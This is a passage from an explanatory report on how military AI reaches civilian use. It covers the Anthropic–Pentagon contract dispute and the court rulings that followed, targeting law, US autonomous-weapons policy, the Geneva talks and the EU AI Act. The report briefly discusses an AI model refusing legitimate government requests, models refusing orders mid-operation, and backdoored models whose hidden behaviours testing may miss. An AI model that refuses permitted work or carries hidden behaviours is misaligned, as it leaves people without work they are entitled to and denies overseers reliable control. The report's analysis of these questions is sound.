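A more recent case from Baltimore fits the thesis well. As an Air Force officer, Ross McNutt helped develop an aerial camera system that American forces used in Iraq to trace people who planted roadside bombs. After leaving the service, he founded a company that flew planes over Baltimore for the city's police in 2020. Their cameras could record movement across about 90 per cent of the city, and analysts followed people and cars to and from crime scenes. The analysts did much of that work by eye, so the case is more an example of bringing a military method home than of using AI.

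The thesis fits the other tools less well. The laser reached El Paso through an equipment loan, which is one of the routes Coyne and Hall describe, but the Pentagon had been testing it in remote parts of the United States and lent it because of drones at the border. The Pentagon's face-recognition programme was meant from the start to help law enforcement as well as soldiers and spies. Neither tool had to be proven on a foreign population first. Coyne and Hall also concentrate on methods that returned home. To find out how often methods return, researchers would need to follow many that were used abroad, including those that never came back.

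Military methods may now come home more easily through software and paperwork than they once did through people. Under the revised DHS directive, staff are to share their own AI models and code across the government where the law allows, and copying a program costs almost nothing. Under Hegseth's memorandum, if an overseas command has cleared a counter-drone weapon as safe, officials at a base in the United States facing the same threat must use that work to speed up their own approval. This saves time when conditions are similar, but officials could also carry over the overseas command's assumptions about how many civilians are nearby.

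Several institutions have stopped or slowed such transfers. In June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled, by eight votes to seven, that Baltimore's flights probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, though the city had already ended the contract. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, but parts of the research reportedly continued at the NSA. The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars soldiers from enforcing civilian law, but it does not stop the Army from lending a laser to an agency with the authority to do so. Other possible barriers include a supplier's contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance and the European Union's rule that a military AI system put to civilian use must meet civilian requirements.

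The barriers work best when an outside body can act before harm occurs. The FAA could close the airspace over El Paso within hours of deciding that the laser might be dangerous, though the closure was itself disruptive. Nobody had comparable power to stop the Detroit police from acting on a false match. Williams could challenge the match only after his arrest, and the city took more than four years to agree to change its rules.

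## Anthropic's contract limits and the court cases over them

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses AI by attaching conditions to the sale. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon banned Claude from its work. Two federal courts have since ruled on the ban, with opposite results.

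Anthropic cited the unreliability of its own product as a reason to restrict the product's use, whereas Google left Project Maven under pressure from its employees.

### Why Anthropic set each limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that he would not knowingly supply a product that put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". It is unclear whether he also meant foreign civilians, who would be in the most danger from a weapon used abroad.

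Amodei did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to American defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons need oversight that does not yet exist, because they cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops. The case for the weapons limit therefore rests mainly on the risk of failure, and much of it would lapse if the models became good enough.

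Amodei's main reason for the surveillance limit would apply even if Claude never made a mistake. The American government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He was concerned that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A more accurate model would make this easier. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Fixing this reliability problem would not have resolved the company's civil liberties objection.

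Only the weapons limit, then, is relevant to whether the risk of failure can justify a restriction. Amodei's public statement gives no error rate to support it. In an email of 15 January 2026, he told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer is well placed to know about these, but it also has a reputation to protect, and outsiders cannot check its judgement without seeing the evidence. Kenneth Payne's war games included an older Claude model, but they tested how it handled a nuclear crisis, not whether it could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

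### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting limits on how the military uses AI. Hegseth's January memorandum requires the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives".

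This argument is serious even for people who support both of Anthropic's limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If suppliers could set conditions on military operations, another company might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally.

However, a supplier that sets conditions does not force anyone to buy, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. Requiring that use be lawful is also a weak safeguard where the law has not been updated for the technology, which is what Amodei complained about in the case of surveillance.

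The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have hardly constrained it at the time, but they also would not have prevented any planned harm. A government can reasonably reject a condition it does not expect to break, because its needs may change and other suppliers may ask for the same condition.

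Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued that the limits could get soldiers killed. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. He called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said the limits concerned only broad areas of use.

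The two accounts may describe the same offer. Anthropic may have seen exceptions as making its limits more flexible, but an officer would have to ask for one and wait for an answer. In Michael's example of a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, a phone call could take too long. A flat ban would be safer in this respect, because planners would know in advance not to rely on Claude.

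A model can also refuse a request on its own. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Such a refusal may only delay a health official, but it could be deadly in a system tracking a missile. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

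An unwanted refusal is misbehaviour, like a wrong identification, and it endangers the army's own side and the people it is defending. But a refusal is usually easier to notice than a wrong identification, and testers can check for refusals by giving the model realistic requests before anyone depends on it. Keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons would also remove the risk of its refusing to fire one. Michael's argument is therefore a good reason to settle a model's limits before a war and to have a backup, but a weaker reason to reject all limits.

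### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of what is publicly known about the dispute. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure. But he gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

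He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that national security depended on it.

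The next afternoon, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth formally issued the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

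Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review his use of one of them. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation it was reviewing. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

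### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post and published parts of the contract the next day. The agreement allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Under its terms, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

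OpenAI's amended surveillance terms are fairly close to what Anthropic wanted, though much depends on what counts as intentional. Its weapons terms are much looser. Anthropic would have kept Claude out of every fully autonomous weapon until it thought the technology was ready. OpenAI's clause applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Pentagon's policy permits some autonomous weapons after a senior review. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit simply by changing its policy.

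OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, rather than install them on devices such as drones, and would keep control of its safety software. These controls could prevent some uses that a contract can only forbid. But safety software that blocks a request can produce the kind of refusal Michael fears, so the Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI some of the risk it cited against Anthropic.

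In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Nobody outside OpenAI and the military can say how well the measures work, because OpenAI has not published the whole contract and the military uses the models on classified networks.

### The ruling in California

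On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The first law at issue, Section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found no reason to suspect that the company would commit sabotage.

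She also examined Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The company gave evidence that once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or disable it. The government offered no rebuttal and dropped the claim. It then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before the department approves it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

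Testing may be a weaker safeguard than she suggests, because it can miss hidden behaviours like those Hubinger and colleagues built into their models. But this would be equally true of a model from OpenAI or Google. The government's case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

Lin concluded that the distrust was a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and he announced the designation before anyone had written a justification. The limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance. Michael's friendly email of 4 March did not fit his description of the company as hostile two days earlier.

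Lin found procedural faults as well. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations first, and Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not be enough. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and did not defend it.

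She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or to accept the limits. It remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Hegseth had made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 (California) | 2018 act (Washington) |
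|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. In their view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions".

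The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable milder option. According to the National Law Review, they thought he could cut ties with Anthropic completely rather than undertake a slow and costly review of every system that used Claude. They saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its contract terms. They thought the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections afterwards.

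Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as saying Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She warned that the government could now use the label against any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction officials disliked.

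The National Law Review's examples suggest that her worry is realistic. An online service that cuts off customers who do not pay can "deny" the government access, and a company that sends out software updates can "manipulate" its program. If ordinary features like these qualify, the definition excludes very few suppliers, and the main protection left is the government's own restraint. Still, the majority's reading has one practical advantage, because soldiers who depend on a system that stops working during an attack are in the same danger whether or not its maker meant well.

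### Why the rulings could differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, because they thought the 2018 act did not require one. The court reached the opposite conclusion from Lin on only some issues, although CCIA writes that it "found the opposite."

The courts disagreed about free speech, among other things. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, whereas Katsas and Rao thought it was ending a failed contract negotiation. They differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin also had to judge Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's business with contractors, which went far beyond what was needed to remove Claude from military systems. The judges in Washington reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon supplies, which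 looks much more like an ordinary decision not to buy. Even so, both courts considered the same dispute and disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

Lin and Katsas also described the limits differently. Lin found that the usage policy was only a contractual promise, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas stressed that the company builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be true, because a contract governs what customers may ask for and training affects how the model responds. But Michael's fear of a refusal in mid-operation applies only to training, because a contract clause cannot make an installed model stop working.

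The ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in the department's work, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a supporting brief. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the court does not appear to have decided by December whether to rehear it.

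### What a supplier's limit can achieve

Neither ruling stops a supplier from refusing to sell AI for a use it considers unsafe, or the government from buying elsewhere. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the government can also have the supplier removed from other contractors' military work because of restrictions the supplier applied in good faith. A company's limit therefore protects outsiders only while the government accepts it or cannot find a substitute, and the Pentagon had a substitute within hours.

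The exclusion keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted, but the danger to bystanders depends on the model that replaces it. If Amodei is right that no current system is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a rival's model in such a weapon would put the same people at risk.

The dispute may also make failures harder to discover. Developers often know about a model's faults before anyone else. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing such faults. Her ruling gives these experts some protection. But a company that reads the decision in Washington may decide it is safer to accept "any lawful use" and say nothing about which uses its model cannot handle.

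Neither court decided, or needed to decide, whether Claude is too unreliable to choose targets. Lin recorded Anthropic's opinion that it was, but considered only whether the government had acted lawfully. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They meant this to support the Pentagon's distrust, but it is close to Amodei's reason for the weapons limit. If officers cannot predict when a model will refuse an order, they have reason to doubt that they can predict whom it will identify as a target.

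The Pentagon has not publicly answered that concern. According to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, the former officials complain that the Pentagon never considered the specific risks of the two uses Anthropic refused. Each side could cite the safety standard in Trump's NSPM-11, signed three months after the designation. The Pentagon could argue that a model that refuses legitimate orders is hard to steer, and Anthropic could argue that a model that picks the wrong targets is not reliable.

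The standard leaves the judgement to the government, as the Pentagon wanted, but officials cannot judge well without testing a model in the weapon's actual role. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published such a test. Amodei knows the product well and was willing to lose a contract worth up to $200 million over his warning, which is a good reason to take the risk seriously. But without a published test, his warning is an opinion and does not show how large the risk is.

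## Legal limits on military AI

An army at war must obey the law of armed conflict, whatever terms its suppliers set. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. Four of its rules apply to AI, although the treaty does not mention it.

- *Distinction* (Article 51): armies may not aim at civilians or use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military target.
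- *Proportionality* (Article 51): they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- *Precautions in attack* (Article 57): planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.
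- *Review of new weapons* (Article 36): a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

The Protocol protects civilians whatever their nationality, which contradicts the premise that harm to the enemy is acceptable in war. Iranian and American children, for example, have the same legal protection from enemy missiles. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that he is, and a similar presumption covers schools.

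A targeting program that wrongly flags someone as a fighter has usually flagged a civilian. So if someone who defends tolerating failures limits "the enemy" to fighters, whom an army may usually attack, the claim that failures mainly harm the enemy becomes much harder to defend.

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the treaty binds none of the three. The United States still accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds every state, and the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. In 2023 it revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless information indicates otherwise.

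### When the software is wrong

An attack that kills civilians by mistake can be legal. Lawyers judge a commander by what he could reasonably have known when he attacked, so a strike on a school may be lawful if he checked the target properly but the evidence was misleading. This makes the duty to take precautions the most important of the four rules for decision-support software. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds when he could have taken an hour has not done everything feasible, but a crew with one minute to identify an approaching missile may have. A shortage of time is harder to excuse if the army created it by choosing to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

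Autonomous weapons make proportionality harder to judge. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Without knowing the place and time, commanders can only guess how many civilians will be nearby. They can reduce the uncertainty by limiting the weapon to a small area for a few minutes, or to a stretch of sea where there are only warships.

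The treaty also sets no maximum error rate. Suppose that software picks out buildings as command posts and is right nine times in ten, and that a strike on a wrongly chosen building kills four civilians on average. The expected number of civilian deaths from misidentification is then 0.4 per strike, which a commander might consider proportionate if the command post is important. Over 1,000 strikes, the army would kill about 400 civilians by mistake. Commanders apply the proportionality rule to one attack at a time, so it is unclear whether anyone has a duty to weigh the 400 deaths together.

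Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether new weapons are legal, but each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the results. The article covers weapons and any "means or method of warfare", and it is unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as either. Even a state that reviews such software has to decide when an update makes it new enough to review again. The United States could face that decision every few weeks if the Pentagon meets its target of fielding commercial models within 30 days.

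Punishment is even rarer. To convict someone of a war crime for attacking civilians, prosecutors must generally prove that the person did so wilfully. International judges have sometimes counted recklessness as wilful, but an officer who trusted faulty software in good faith would probably not be found reckless.

These rules do not cover everyone whom military AI can harm. Distinction and proportionality do not protect troops from their own side's mistakes, so they did not protect the two airmen in the Tornado from an allied Patriot. The law of armed conflict also does not govern ordinary policing, such as Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. The NSA did not carry out an attack when it kept a Windows flaw secret and then lost the tool that exploited it. The rules are more likely to cover NotPetya because Russia was already fighting Ukraine, but lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer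 without physically damaging anything is an attack.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises it as requiring commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and to obey the laws of war. An officer may exercise this judgement in advance, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, because the directive does not require anyone to approve each shot.

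Before an autonomous weapon reaches the field, its developers must do several things.

1. Before formal development begins, they must persuade three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the design meets the directive's requirements.
2. They must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
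3. They must get a legal review and, before fielding, a second approval from senior officials.
4. If they later change the system, or if it changes through machine learning, they must test it again.

The second step deals more directly than anything in Additional Protocol I with the failures that endanger bystanders. It requires developers to reduce the probability and consequences of an unintended engagement. But the directive sets no numerical limit on that probability, so the protection it offers depends on how strict the senior officials are.

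They do not review every weapon that can fire by itself. An operator-supervised system that defends a base or ship against sudden attack can skip the senior approvals, although developers still have to test it. This exemption makes some sense, because armed forces have long experience with such weapons and a delay could get a crew killed, but it covers the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior approvals, though not the legal review. Because no statute requires these approvals, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board appears able to waive them too.

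More importantly, the directive applies only to weapons and excludes cyber tools, so its requirements do not cover Maven's target recommendations or an agent that breaks into computers. Someone could comply with it fully and still fire a missile at a school because of an outdated database entry.

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. The government had published no new version by late September, according to a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). A revision could close some of the gaps, for example by covering software that recommends targets, or it could drop the senior approvals. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that part of the difficulty is that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating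 the definitions.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Congress could protect these rules from waiver by putting them in a statute, normally the annual defence authorisation act. So far, it has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires periodic reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. It also sets a national policy that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

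Members of Congress can therefore learn of a weakened directive even if the public does not. But the committees would receive the notice only after the Pentagon had changed the directive, so the reporting requirement doesn't prevent the change.

Congress had not settled the content of the act for fiscal year 2027 by late October 2026, three weeks after that fiscal year began. On 22 October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" on safety, ethics and legal obligations. This was one group's position and doesn't indicate what Congress would accept. Each chamber writes its own version of the bill, and negotiators then decide what stays in the final text. A limit on military AI in one version has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs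 it.

How much the final act protects people outside the military depends largely on whether it covers only weapons that select their own targets. If Congress simply copied the directive into law, it would prevent the senior reviews from being waived but leave out decision-support software, cyber agents and models shared with civilians.

### The Geneva conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They ended their talks early on 21 November without committing to negotiate binding rules.

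Instead, they gave an expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. This is still a small step forward, because the group's previous mandate only allowed it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said the new work would clarify which weapons existing law allows states to prohibit and which it only allows them to regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

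On the last night of talks, supporters of a treaty made large concessions. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that a majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree that Russia led the resistance.

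Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the UN negotiations on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Other counts measure different kinds of support. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed more than 70 states as ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate. Voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than accepting limits on its own weapons.

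The positions of several military powers are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that European and NATO states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of them may have been willing to accept a protocol they did not want.

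China's support for a treaty may also be narrower than it seems. In a 2018 position paper, China described the weapons it had in mind as impossible to stop once started and able to learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon in use meets that description, so a treaty based on it would restrict almost nothing.

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons pose new problems because their users cannot fully predict what they will do. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the Red Cross contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The UN human rights office adds that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals may get them too. A treaty could reduce the number of factories that make such weapons and governments that sell them, though it would not stop a criminal from adapting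 a commercial drone.

Opponents say that existing humanitarian law is enough, and it does already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. The United States has also argued in these talks that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, which would be a good reason to avoid a broad ban. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* objects that no binding standards govern how armies design, test and deploy AI, and neither point answers that objection. A state can accept that its weapons must distinguish civilians from fighters but never find out how often they fail to do so. A simpler explanation for the resistance, given in the Los Angeles Times story, is that leading developers of these weapons want fewer restrictions.

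The expert group's draft was already weaker when the conference began. In early September, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and a provision for a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fakti. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, so the other states accepted the weaker text.

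According to Xinhua's account of the same Post story, several of the deleted safeguards resemble requirements in the Pentagon's own directive. The United States may have opposed them because it can change its own directive at any time but could not change a treaty alone. That would be an understandable reason to refuse a treaty, but the safeguards themselves seem practical, because the Pentagon has worked under similar ones for years.

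The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) gives a working definition covering weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A system that recommends targets for an officer to approve would fall outside this definition. A treaty built on it would probably not apply to Lavender or Maven, even if the officer only clicked a button.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* proposes a different test. A system would need stricter oversight if it cannot function without machine learning and that machine learning helps to choose or advise on the use of lethal force, with or without a person's approval. This would cover Maven and Lavender but not a ship's gun that follows fixed rules. The test seems to better fit how people have been harmed in recent wars, though it would still miss military hacking tools, surveillance and faults that spread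 through a shared model.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bot Mutiny reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, while the United States had proposed taking five years. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, however, and would probably stay out of this one. A ban can still change the behaviour of countries that never sign it, because fewer companies make the weapon and using it becomes more embarrassing. But Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, so even members may abandon a ban that a dangerous neighbour ignores.

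### The European Union's military exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with spillover from military to civilian use more directly than any of these rules. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of each member state and because international law is a more suitable way to regulate lethal force. After Geneva, relying on international law leaves European civilians dependent on rules that states may not finish before 2028 and may not make binding.

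The exemption ends if an organisation uses a military AI system for civilian, humanitarian, police or public security purposes, even temporarily. The organisation must then make sure that the system complies with the Act. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian use must make it comply from the start. The detail about temporary use is in the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, though the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) supports the same reading.

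If an army lends a face-recognition program to the police in an EU country, the army's own approval is not enough for the police to use it under the EU's AI Act. The police may use it to identify people in public places in real time only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. For searches of recorded video, the Act classifies the program as *high-risk*, a category whose requirements include accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Once those requirements apply, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt the police from this last rule.

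This rule directly addresses the worry that civilians will inherit an army's lower safety standards. The police have to meet the civilian requirements when they start using the system, so a victim does not first have to discover the fault and sue. The army can still use the same system on a battlefield, which makes the rule easier for governments to accept than a general restriction.

It misses several other ways that military AI can harm the public:

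- **National security at home.** A government can watch its own citizens and claim the exemption by calling the purpose national security. The EU's highest court has held in earlier cases that merely invoking national security does not put a measure outside EU law, but it has not settled how far that reasoning applies to the Act's explicit exemption.
- **Systems that are not high-risk.** The Act has few requirements for most AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes identifying people and managing power supplies but does not mention counter-drone weapons. If border police in Europe borrowed a laser like the one at El Paso, the Act would apply, but perhaps without the strict requirements.
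- **Parts of a system.** The exemption rule deals with someone putting a whole system to a new use. A developer that trained a civilian model on the output of a military copy could pass on a hidden fault without transferring any military system. The Act does have separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and those for the most capable models include testing, so a developer might find the fault that way.
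- **Stolen tools.** A thief who publishes a military hacking tool will not first bring it into line with European law, and the Act does not cover tools without AI, such as EternalBlue.

The Act also does not protect civilians in a war zone, because the exemption covers the strikes that might kill them. It could not have helped Williams in Detroit or the passengers at El Paso, because it does not govern American police and border officers in the United States. The nearest US equivalent for counter-drone weapons is the November agreement that lets the FAA assess their safety, and the departments that signed it can change it without congressional approval.

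## When a risk to outsiders justifies a restriction

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate, so officials who want to restrict a military AI system have to decide how much danger to other people is too much. That depends partly on whose safety counts for more. Two pairs of writers argued about this in The New York Review of Books in 2009, after Israel's war in Gaza that winter.

### Soldiers or foreign civilians first

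Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, had written ethical principles for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. The principles rank the people a state should try to protect. Its own civilians come first, then uninvolved foreigners in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, and then uninvolved foreigners anywhere else. Kasher and Yadlin thought Israel did not effectively control Gaza, so an Israeli soldier ranked above a civilian there.

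In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) base their argument mainly on the fact that a soldier is also a citizen. They imagine a soldier asking the state what justifies the danger of his mission. The state can answer that he is defending its people. But they think it has no good answer if it puts him in extra danger to spare a terrorist's neighbours after warning them to leave. They hold the terrorists who hide among those neighbours primarily responsible for the harm.

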